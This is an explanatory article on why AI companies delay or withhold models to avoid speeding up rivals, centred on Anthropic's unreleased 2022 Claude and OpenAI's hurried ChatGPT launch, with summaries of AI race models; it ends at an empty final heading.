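# Delaying or withholding AI models to avoid speeding up competition

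## How releasing a model can speed up rivals

Companies that build large AI models usually sell access to them as soon as they can. A few times, though, a developer has held back a finished model or delayed work on the next one, saying this was partly to avoid pushing competitors to move faster. The main cases are Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 and OpenAI's wait before launching GPT-4 in March 2023. Both American companies make language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

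OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that came with the model, uses "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings advanced AI sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a careful company has more influence on other companies when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

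### From a trained model to a product

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data and much of the computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Developers then tune it by training it on worked examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. They alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and web access, and decide who can use it.

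A release makes a model available to people outside the company, whether as a product, through a programming interface or as weights that anyone can download. A company can wait months after training a model before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe it, and was still testing the launch version on March 10, 2023. Companies can also delay research papers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies, estimates that OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, four months later than it could have. For Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, the estimate is nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

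So the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models in existence, is normally some months ahead of the public frontier, which counts only released models. Part of that gap is time spent on necessary work, and part may be deliberate delay, but the two look much the same from outside.

### What rivals gain from a release

The most valuable thing a competitor can learn from a release may be that the approach works. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build something similar. According to a Rethink Priorities study, they lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them larger improved them so predictably. DeepMind had a better model seven months later. Among the factors that helped other developers, the study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of sponsored computing and free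 software tools. It estimates that if the key papers had stayed unpublished, six months would have passed before anyone else made the discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This estimate is one researcher's judgement from a handful of cases, and the interval matters as much as the central figure.

A launch also shows what customers want. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect other countries chiefly by raising demand there for competitors' products.

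One company's model release can raise the value of other AI companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the few days around these releases, shares in the firms most exposed to AI did better than shares in the least exposed. A higher share price does not necessarily lead a company to spend more on training, however. There is less evidence about the effect on staff. A successful release presumably draws engineers to the company behind it and to the field generally, but it is harder to tell when recruitment changed than when a share price did.

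Once a model is released, rivals can copy from it through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to begin with. But it spreads capability even when the stronger model's weights stay secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Such accusations are disputed. When Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, the industry researcher Tian Feng replied that distillation is common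 practice and that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Distillation requires access to a model's answers, which outsiders do not have if the model is unreleased.

A release can also speed up rivals by making them afraid of launching late. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models releases as a preemption game, in which each side gains by moving before the other. In the version with two equal developers and cheap releases, each launches a month or two after its rival, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times a year. The paper's data show an even shorter gap for Anthropic, which made eight of the 30 frontier versions in the sample. The median one came out a week after a rival's. Building a frontier model takes longer than that, so if a competitor's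 launch has any effect on that timescale, it must be on the last steps, such as testing and the decision to ship. Launches are also so frequent that some of the closeness may be coincidence.

Releasing a model can also slow rivals down. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* points out that freely available models tend to reduce the value of intellectual property. If anyone can download a good model, a company stands to earn less from building its own and has less reason to hurry. This argument applies much less to the paid access that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

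### Four things a developer can hold back

Restraint means that a developer delays or withholds a demonstration, a release, a training run or its own use of a model when it could have gone ahead. Who slows down depends largely on which of these the developer holds back.

A developer that withholds a demonstration or research paper avoids giving rivals proof that its approach works. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the company's policy of generally not publishing work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up that progress, and of trying to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. The example of GPT-3 suggests that withholding proof could delay rivals that have the means to build a similar model but aren't convinced it would work. However, the information can get out when employees change jobs or investors ask for demonstrations, and a credible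 rumour may convince rivals as well as a paper would.

Withholding a model keeps competitors from copying its answers and from seeing that customers will pay for it. But if the company has already announced what the model can do, competitors know that those capabilities are achievable. The developer doesn't have to slow down either, because its staff can keep using the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and adds that, by Anthropic's account, the model made staff four times as productive on average.

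Of 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Some saw an advantage in faster in-house research, and one mentioned the risk of distillation. A company that withholds a model may therefore be using it to speed up its own research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this situation for firms that have agreed to go slowly. The longer the lag between a firm's internal and public capability, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it becomes to break the agreement. Long lags also create an overhang of unreleased capability, which can reach the public all at once when a firm releases it.

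A developer can also act earlier by postponing a training run, which delays its next model but leaves its current ones on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that customers lost nothing when Anthropic moved a pretraining run from November 2026 to January. Rivals have nothing to react to until the month the delayed model would have been released, and they may use that time to catch up.

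A developer can also restrict internal use by setting itself a waiting period, a fixed time after it has built a model during which it may not use the model to develop more capable ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this could matter more than any release date because internal use is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", so choices that no outsider sees determine which products exist later, and when. A waiting period slows the company that observes it, but it slows others only if they were hurrying to keep up with that company.

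### Why a stated motive is hard to check

Fear of a race is one of several reasons to delay releasing a model. A developer may also worry that criminals will misuse it, or that visible harm will damage the company's reputation and drive customers away. Or the product may be unfinished, in which case the delay is not restraint, because the company could not have released it.

These motives call for different behaviour, so a company's actions give outsiders some evidence of which one it has. A company that fears a race should keep quiet about its model, while one that fears misuse can announce the model publicly and still restrict access to it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a policy of the second kind, with Mythos Preview as its main case. The developer gives the newest model to defenders of computer systems first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. This may be a sound defence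 against hackers, but it does little to calm competitors, because they learn that such a model is possible and roughly how good it is.

Companies delay or withhold models for a mix of reasons. OpenAI called acceleration risk "one of the reasons" it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, but some of that work would have taken time whatever rivals were doing. Keeping a model in-house also speeds up the owner's research and stops others from copying it, so a purely selfish company might make the same choice as a public-spirited one. A company in the lead also has its own reasons to want the whole field to slow down. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

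Outsiders have little evidence of whether a company is using a withheld model internally, or why it withheld the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, acknowledges that part of its description is speculative because outsiders have little insight. Better evidence comes from a costly signal, an action that shows intent credibly because the actor gives something up to take it. A company that gives up revenue by waiting is more believable than one that only expresses regret about the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to go slower. Such evaluators could confirm that a model was unused, but could hardly confirm why. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power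 towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. They suggest that developers give such details to regulators, or to third parties under a duty of confidentiality.

### Four questions for each case

It is unclear from theory whether one company's restraint slows the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which companies get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, and a common rule limiting research would stretch this to 69 months. In this model, restraint by a single company achieves much less and does not slow the race, because every other company still gains as much as before from speeding up. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes a model with the opposite result, in which a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors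 to slow down too. This effect depends on rivals knowing about the commitment and believing it, so a company that hides a model to avoid alarming rivals cannot also reassure them by its example.

The cases have to supply the evidence, and four questions apply to each:

1. What did the developer hold back: a demonstration, a release, a training run or internal use?
2. What reason did it give at the time? An explanation from a year later, when everyone knows how things turned out, counts for less.
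3. What did rivals do in the meantime?
4. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The hardest question is how much time delaying or withholding a model gains, meaning how much later some event happens than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the figure is always an estimate, but the gap between competitors limits it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival would have launched a similar model within three months anyway, a company that withholds its own for a year delays the public's first sight of that capability by at most three months.

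## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not launch it publicly until March 14, 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, on November 30, 2022. Amodei says Anthropic held Claude back partly because it feared setting off a race. Anthropic, Amodei and another co-founder have explained the decision on at least four occasions, and their explanations don't quite match.

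### From the first version to the launch

Anthropic was then about a year old. Amodei and six senior colleagues had resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded the company early the next year. Co-founder Tom Brown, who had worked on the engineering of GPT-3, told the startup investor Y Combinator in August 2025 that he spent most of the first year building the software to train a model and finding the computing power to run it, according to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. About 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that the company had roughly 50 staff by the summer of 2022.

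It is unclear when the model was ready. *Core views on AI safety* put its training in spring 2022. Perrigo wrote that Anthropic finished it that summer, some three months before ChatGPT, or around the end of August. Brown remembered a version of Claude running as a bot in Slack, the workplace chat program, "maybe" nine months before ChatGPT, or around the beginning of March. These dates could refer to different stages of one project, since a developer can use an early version long before the final one is ready. Perrigo's account implies that Anthropic had a finished chatbot about three months before OpenAI launched its own, while Brown's implies that it had a usable one perhaps nine months before.

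Anthropic later sold a slightly different model from the one it held back, which Amodei has called an early version. The early model awed the team that built it, according to Perrigo, and Anthropic kept testing it internally. In March 2023, Anthropic released the product in two versions, Claude and a cheaper, faster one named Claude Instant. Outside companies had by then tried the product for months.

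Some outsiders had access much earlier. When Brown mentioned the Slack bot, the interviewers recalled that Y Combinator had had it in its Slack, apparently in the same period. So people at Y Combinator, which funds technology startups, could probably talk to Claude before ChatGPT existed. In late 2022 Anthropic ran an invitation-only beta, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot to Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The companies that tested Claude before the launch included the notes and documents app Notion, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the question-and-answer site Quora.

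Quora also offered Claude to users of its chat app, Poe. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), quotes a Poe user who found Claude "more conversational than ChatGPT", so members of the public were using it before the official launch. Even on March 14, Anthropic did not open Claude to everyone, and businesses had to request access. The company widened access in steps, and the launch was only one of them. It is unclear whether the closed beta began before or after ChatGPT came out. If it began before, Anthropic was already moving towards a release when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

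### How the stated reasons changed

The earliest of the four explanations takes up a few sentences in *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on March 8, 2023, six days before the launch. Anthropic first states its policy of being sparing in what it publishes and demonstrates of its capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. It then says that it decided to use Claude for safety research before deploying it publicly, and that it had since begun to deploy it because "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller".

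That passage does not mention a race. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic warns that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy systems they can't trust. Anthropic did not connect this warning to its decision about Claude, though a reader easily could. Its stated worry was about advancing the technology, which is broader than the worry that rivals will cut corners because they are afraid of falling behind.

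Safety research was a plausible use for the model. Anthropic argued in the same essay that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A company that wanted to develop such methods needed a model like Claude even if it didn't sell one. Anthropic restricted only the release. It kept using Claude internally and doing capabilities research, which it says produces the models that its safety researchers study.

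By 2024, Amodei was explicitly giving competition as a motive, telling Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Perrigo added that Amodei had worried about the consequences of releasing Claude. Amodei was still unsure about the decision, which he suspected was right but called "not totally clear-cut".

On a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath in February 2026, Amodei gave the shortest and firmest explanation of the decision. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time "to build these systems safely". This time he put the race first, and he did not mention safety research on Claude itself in the quoted remarks.

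The story has always been that Anthropic had a working Claude before ChatGPT, did not launch it, and had safety in mind. Over three years, concern about a race became more prominent in that story. Hindsight may have contributed, because after ChatGPT a race was the obvious thing to have feared. But Anthropic published its concern about speeding up the field in 2023, in the same paragraph that describes the decision, so Amodei did not invent the motive later. More likely, he came to emphasize it more strongly.

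Perrigo's suggestion that Amodei was worried about unleashing Claude itself fits poorly with *Core views on AI safety*, where Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not believe the systems then available posed "an imminent concern". Amodei's 2026 comment about a lack of time makes more sense if he was referring to later, stronger systems, which a race would bring sooner.

All four explanations date from after ChatGPT's launch, and none quotes a memo or message from 2022. The Y Combinator interviewers do not work for Anthropic, so their recollection is useful support for the claim that an early Claude existed and worked. They added nothing about why Anthropic did not sell it. Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was public and well documented. It has been since March 2023, but the evidence for the motive is still what the people who made the decision said afterwards.

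### What else could have kept Claude off the market

Brown's version is the least flattering to Anthropic, which is a reason to take it seriously. According to Brown, the founders did not know at first whether they would make a product at all. When they had the Slack bot, they were unsure whether launching it would be good for the world, and they hadn't thought very hard about how the company was supposed to do good. These doubts were vaguer than a fear of arms races. They are compatible with that fear, since a race is an obvious way for a launch to be bad for the world, but Brown did not mention a race in that part of the interview.

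Brown, who was responsible for Anthropic's computing, also gave a practical reason. He thinks in hindsight that the company could not have launched Claude in 2022 because it had not built the serving infrastructure, meaning the chips and software needed to answer many users at once.

Brown explained that Anthropic lacked the infrastructure for a launch because it was unsure about launching, and so "hesitated for too long" to build it. If the company had been unable to launch for some other reason, it would be hard to credit it with restraint. A comment from the time of the launch supports the idea that the doubts came first. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch, in an email quoted by Slashdot, that the company had been investing in serving infrastructure "for several months". That would place the start of serious work around late 2022, well after Anthropic had a usable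 model.

The time Anthropic took to launch Claude after ChatGPT came out gives a rough idea of how unready it was. From November 30, 2022, the company no longer had to worry about starting the race, but it still took 15 weeks to launch. If it had decided to go ahead at the end of August and had taken the same 15 weeks, Claude would have come out in mid-December, two weeks after ChatGPT. A decision in the spring would have left plenty of time to launch before ChatGPT. This estimate is crude because Anthropic may have started preparing before November 30, in which case it needed longer than 15 weeks, or it may have been in no great hurry afterwards.

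A shortage of chips better explains why Anthropic did not launch a mass-market product than why it released nothing to the public. It could have admitted a few thousand people from a waiting list, much as it asked businesses to request access in March 2023. Even a small release would have brought publicity and probably investors. Anthropic seems to have held back more because it doubted that a launch was wise than because it lacked chips.

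Anthropic's finances explain the delay less well. The company had less money than the others building frontier models, which would normally be a reason to start selling early. But Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million through FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, and according to Perrigo, some of the earliest funding came from investors with ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. These backers were presumably more patient than most.

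Funding may better explain why the wait ended. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic would need far more money to train its next models. It therefore had a reason to look for customers and new investors that winter, whatever it thought about races. Neither Amodei nor Brown mentioned funding in their explanations, and the only evidence for this account is the timing.

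It is also unclear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. Perrigo wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune. According to the Y Combinator interview, though, nobody knew before ChatGPT that a chatbot would be such a big deal. A costly signal is more convincing the more the company expects it to cost. Amodei now describes the decision as very expensive commercially, but if Anthropic expected only a modest business from Claude in the summer of 2022, it knowingly gave up less than the decision ended up costing.

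### The rule of releasing second

Anthropic never published a rule for when it would release Claude, but its explanations imply that it would wait until someone else had released something comparable. This rule has two versions, which lead to different behaviour later.

In the 2023 version, the deciding factor is the gap between Claude and the best public model, and a release is acceptable when it would move the public frontier only a little. *Core views on AI safety* refers to a smaller gap, which suggests that Anthropic still thought Claude was somewhat ahead when it wrote the document. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, the same day Anthropic launched Claude, so Claude did not become the best model available.

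In Amodei's 2026 account, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic waited to release Claude until "someone else did", then concluded that "the arms race has kicked off" and felt free to release it. He called the situation a "one-time overhang". On this account, the reason for restraint ended once the race began, because releasing Claude could no longer start it.

Under the 2023 version of the rule, a company that later builds a model clearly better than anything on sale should hold it back until competing models come closer. The 2026 version lets the company release it, since companies are already racing. Anthropic faced this choice by March 2024, when it released Claude 3.

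Both versions take into account that rivals limit how much time a delay can gain. Once a rival has launched, a company that keeps waiting loses customers without delaying the race. Releasing at that point therefore makes sense if the aim was to avoid starting a race, but less sense if the aim was to finish testing, because a rival's launch doesn't make Claude safer.

A company that follows this rule doesn't know how long a delay it will cause, because it can't see its rivals' plans. Amodei said in 2026 that "a couple of other companies" could also see the power of these models. If all of them had followed Anthropic's rule, each would have waited for another to release a model first, until someone who did not share their worries built a similar one. The wait would have ended sooner if even one of them had disagreed with the rule.

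Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In this problem from game theory, two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The comparison fits the commercial side of the decision, because a company that launches gains customers whether or not its rivals launch, but when all of them hurry, they all have less time for safety.

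The prisoner's dilemma fits the safety side less well, because in it one prisoner's silence helps the other even if the other talks. Withholding Claude after ChatGPT came out would have helped hardly anyone, since the benefit of waiting existed only as long as everybody waited. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. A company that mainly wants to avoid a race is content to hold back if it is confident that the others will too, so it most needs a reason for that confidence, such as an agreement or a public promise. Neither Amodei nor Brown mentioned any attempt in 2022 to get such a commitment from OpenAI or Google, or to tell them that Anthropic was waiting.

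## ChatGPT's early launch and how much time the unreleased Claude bought

NDTV quotes Amodei as saying on the February 2026 podcast that "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic holding Claude back. Testing that claim means guessing when the rush to build chatbots would have started if Anthropic had launched first. It also means asking why the rush started when it did, because people who know OpenAI say it hurried ChatGPT out after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot.

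### Thirteen days in November

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot to the public within two weeks. The New York Times described the episode in a February 2023 article that Khaleej Times republished. The order confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4. According to three people with knowledge of the company, the plan had been to release that model in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it. But some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by launching chatbots first. So the staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days after the order.

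The 2023 article did not name the rivals. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), and a June 2026 Reuters story carried by Inside Retail both identify Anthropic as the company whose chatbot OpenAI's leaders had heard about. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours in mid-November about Anthropic's project spurred OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand a chatbot as quickly as possible. One remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". The four also said that OpenAI had "at one point" considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

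These accounts agree that OpenAI was in a hurry and feared being second. They may not be independent, since they rely heavily on anonymous insiders, some of whom could have spoken to more than one reporter. The Reuters sources were also speaking three and a half years later, when Anthropic had become OpenAI's main competitor and an obvious company to blame. The 2023 article is less likely to be shaped by hindsight, but it supports only the weaker claim that executives were afraid of "rival companies" in general. Anthropic's project very likely played some part, but Google also had an unreleased chatbot, and the executives may have been worried about that too.

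None of the accounts explains how the rumour reached OpenAI, but there were several possible routes. People at Y Combinator had apparently been using Claude in Slack, outside companies joined a closed beta in late 2022, and dozens of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI and presumably still had friends there.

### OpenAI's other reasons to launch

OpenAI's executives gave a different account at the time. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a team began building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve language models, because a conversation gives the software constant feedback. The first outside testers were lukewarm and did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the public release as close to a last-ditch attempt, admitted he had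 doubted it would work, and did not mention any rival.

Kahn also noted that OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors, though the company called the timing a coincidence. The New York Times reported that OpenAI also launched early with an old model to get feedback for improving GPT-4.

These reasons explain why OpenAI would want to release an old chatbot at some point, but a rumour explains the two-week deadline much better. Still, feedback for GPT-4 is only useful if it comes before GPT-4 is finished, and a fundraising round has its own timetable, so without the rumour OpenAI might have launched in January rather than March. Officials had also only considered March, and the sources who mentioned it in 2026 knew that GPT-4 had come out that month. The 2023 article said the launch was planned for "early 2023", which could mean any time that winter.

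### How Google and investors reacted

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to start a boom. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, released months earlier, had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. According to Kahn, Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything".

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its launch, and it had over 30 million users by early February. Google, which earned most of its money from search, declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products. The Chinese search company Baidu prepared a similar chatbot for March. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI. Other investors competed for shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion, almost a thousand times the revenue that OpenAI had projected for 2022. The share price of the publisher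 BuzzFeed more than doubled when it announced a deal to use OpenAI's technology. Even Anthropic benefited, and was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million.

Some of OpenAI's rivals complained, with some justification, that the technology behind ChatGPT was not especially new. Google's engineers already knew how to build a chatbot, but Google's managers learned from the launch that tens of millions of people wanted one, and that a competitor could use it to threaten their search business.

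Altman tried to dampen the excitement about ChatGPT. When Brockman announced on Twitter in December that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the post. Two people familiar with Altman's views told The New York Times that he was worried about a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for later products, but they did not mention a fear of speeding up competitors.

### An estimate from the dates

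Anthropic hoped to delay a race between AI companies, and November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT launched, is a reasonable start date for the public race. How much time Anthropic gained by withholding Claude depends heavily on what it might have done instead.

| What Anthropic might have done | When the boom would have started | Compared with November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided at the start of March 2022 to launch, and taken 15 weeks to prepare | Mid-June 2022 | 24 weeks earlier |
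| Launched at the end of August 2022 | End of August 2022 | 13 weeks earlier |
| Decided at the end of August 2022 to launch, and taken 15 weeks to prepare | About when it did, with ChatGPT | Little or no difference |
| Kept Claude completely secret | March 14, 2023, with GPT-4 | 15 weeks later |

The second row reflects the natural reading of Amodei's claim. If Anthropic had a finished chatbot at the end of August that it could have launched at once, and if the public would have reacted as it did to ChatGPT, then not launching delayed the boom by 13 weeks, or about three months.

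The last row shows how much time the rumour may have lost Anthropic. If OpenAI had heard nothing and had launched its chatbot with GPT-4, the boom would have started in mid-March 2023, 28 weeks later than with an August launch. Anthropic got 13 of those weeks and lost the other 15 when OpenAI found out.

The same row has a less comfortable implication for Anthropic. A Claude that nobody knew about would have had the same effect on OpenAI's timing as no Claude at all. On these dates, then, Anthropic delayed the boom by three months compared with launching in August, but brought it forward by three and a half months compared with never building a chatbot. Amodei's claim is about the first comparison, which is the right one for judging the decision not to release Claude, because the model already existed by then. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging whether founding Anthropic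 slowed the field or sped it up, but it is much more speculative, since Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built the same thing there.

All of these figures rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

The first is that Anthropic could have launched at the end of August. If it needed 15 weeks to prepare, as it did after ChatGPT came out, holding back gained no time (third row of the table). The first row assumes that Anthropic began preparing much earlier, when it first had the bot that Brown remembers running in Slack. That bot was presumably worse than the summer's model, so it might not have impressed anyone.

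A second assumption is that people would have liked Claude as much as they liked ChatGPT. BlenderBot's failure shows that releasing a chatbot was not enough to start a boom. ChatGPT's success with an old model suggests that free access for everyone mattered at least as much as the quality of the answers. Anthropic would probably have had to use a waiting list, and it seems very unlikely that the company would have admitted a million people in the first week.

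But even a launch that attracted little public attention might have prompted OpenAI to release ChatGPT. If a rumour could do so in 13 days, an actual launch by Anthropic should have had the same effect. If Anthropic had opened a small waiting list at the end of August, and OpenAI's own chatbot had been far enough along for OpenAI to respond as quickly, ChatGPT would have come out in mid-September and the boom would have started 11 weeks earlier. The evidence that OpenAI was watching Anthropic nervously therefore means that keeping Claude secret was worth less than Anthropic hoped, but it also makes it more likely that releasing Claude would have prompted OpenAI to act.

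The 15 weeks lost to the rumour are less certain than the 13 weeks gained. If OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT in mid-January anyway, to collect feedback or please investors, the rumour brought the launch forward by only six or seven weeks. Another company might also have released a popular chatbot in the meantime.

Withholding Claude could have gained Anthropic time only until November 30, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Singh (2026) argues in *Anthropic* that keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI after that. "A few months" is a fair guess for the effect of the decision itself. Two to three months is most likely if Anthropic really could have launched that summer, and the decision had no effect if it could not.

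### Why a rumour was enough

Theorists had studied how information affects AI races long before ChatGPT. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

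The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1, and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety each team would choose in three situations: when no team knows any team's capability, including its own; when each knows only its own; and when every team knows all teams' capabilities. If two teams have the maximum enmity of 1 and the maximum capability is 2 (twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution), their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when capabilities are public.

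This is because different teams take risks in each situation. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, since it is probably behind. The winner will then have cut corners only if every team is weak, which is fairly unlikely. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, however capable they both are, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak.

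Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is lower and skipping precautions matters more than capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know nothing about capabilities.

In this model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes it for a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. Luck plays a part in that race, and a number called decisiveness sets how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. The winner is random when decisiveness is zero, and the better performer is certain to win when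 it is very high.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, while states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness was above about 6, and less dangerous below that.

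Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States already had a satellite programme but had not treated it as urgent. After Sputnik it hurried, and it put a satellite in orbit four months later. ChatGPT affected Google in much the same way. Like the United States, Google had the means to compete, and it reordered its priorities after seeing a rival's public demonstration.

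The race to build long-range missiles is a closer match for the rumour about Claude. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Because of this belief, the Americans built quickly. When they discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than a thousand.

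Secrecy can keep rivals from speeding up, as it did with South Africa's nuclear weapons program. South Africa pursued the weapons from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had made five more by 1990, without its rivals knowing how far it had got. A software company that shares its chatbot with friendly investors can't expect the same secrecy.

OpenAI's situation in November 2022 does not match any of the scenarios in the two papers, where teams may lack information but never have false information. Neither model includes a team that could go first and chooses not to, so neither can show how a rival would respond to one. The rumour was correct that Anthropic had a chatbot, but OpenAI could not learn from it whether Anthropic intended to launch. OpenAI's executives probably assumed that it did, as most people would have in their place, because companies normally build products to sell them.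 They may even have been right by then, if Anthropic's closed beta was a step towards a release.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of a rival matters more than appetite for risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a risk to the player who chose it, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The experimenters concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind could produce unsafe choices, so risk preferences alone did not explain them. The result fits what OpenAI's employees described, although volunteers in a game are in a different position from executives running a company.

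Most of the evidence from 2022 is about timing rather than safety, the subject of both race models. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT less than it had restricted its image generator, DALL-E 2. The New York Times attributed this to executives, including Altman, who had found the earlier safeguards heavy-handed, and not to the two-week deadline. The models also assume that one winner takes everything and that failure is catastrophic for everyone. Neither was true of chatbots in 2022, so the models are more useful for explaining why OpenAI hurried than for estimating how much harm its haste caused.

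### What a few months were worth in 2022

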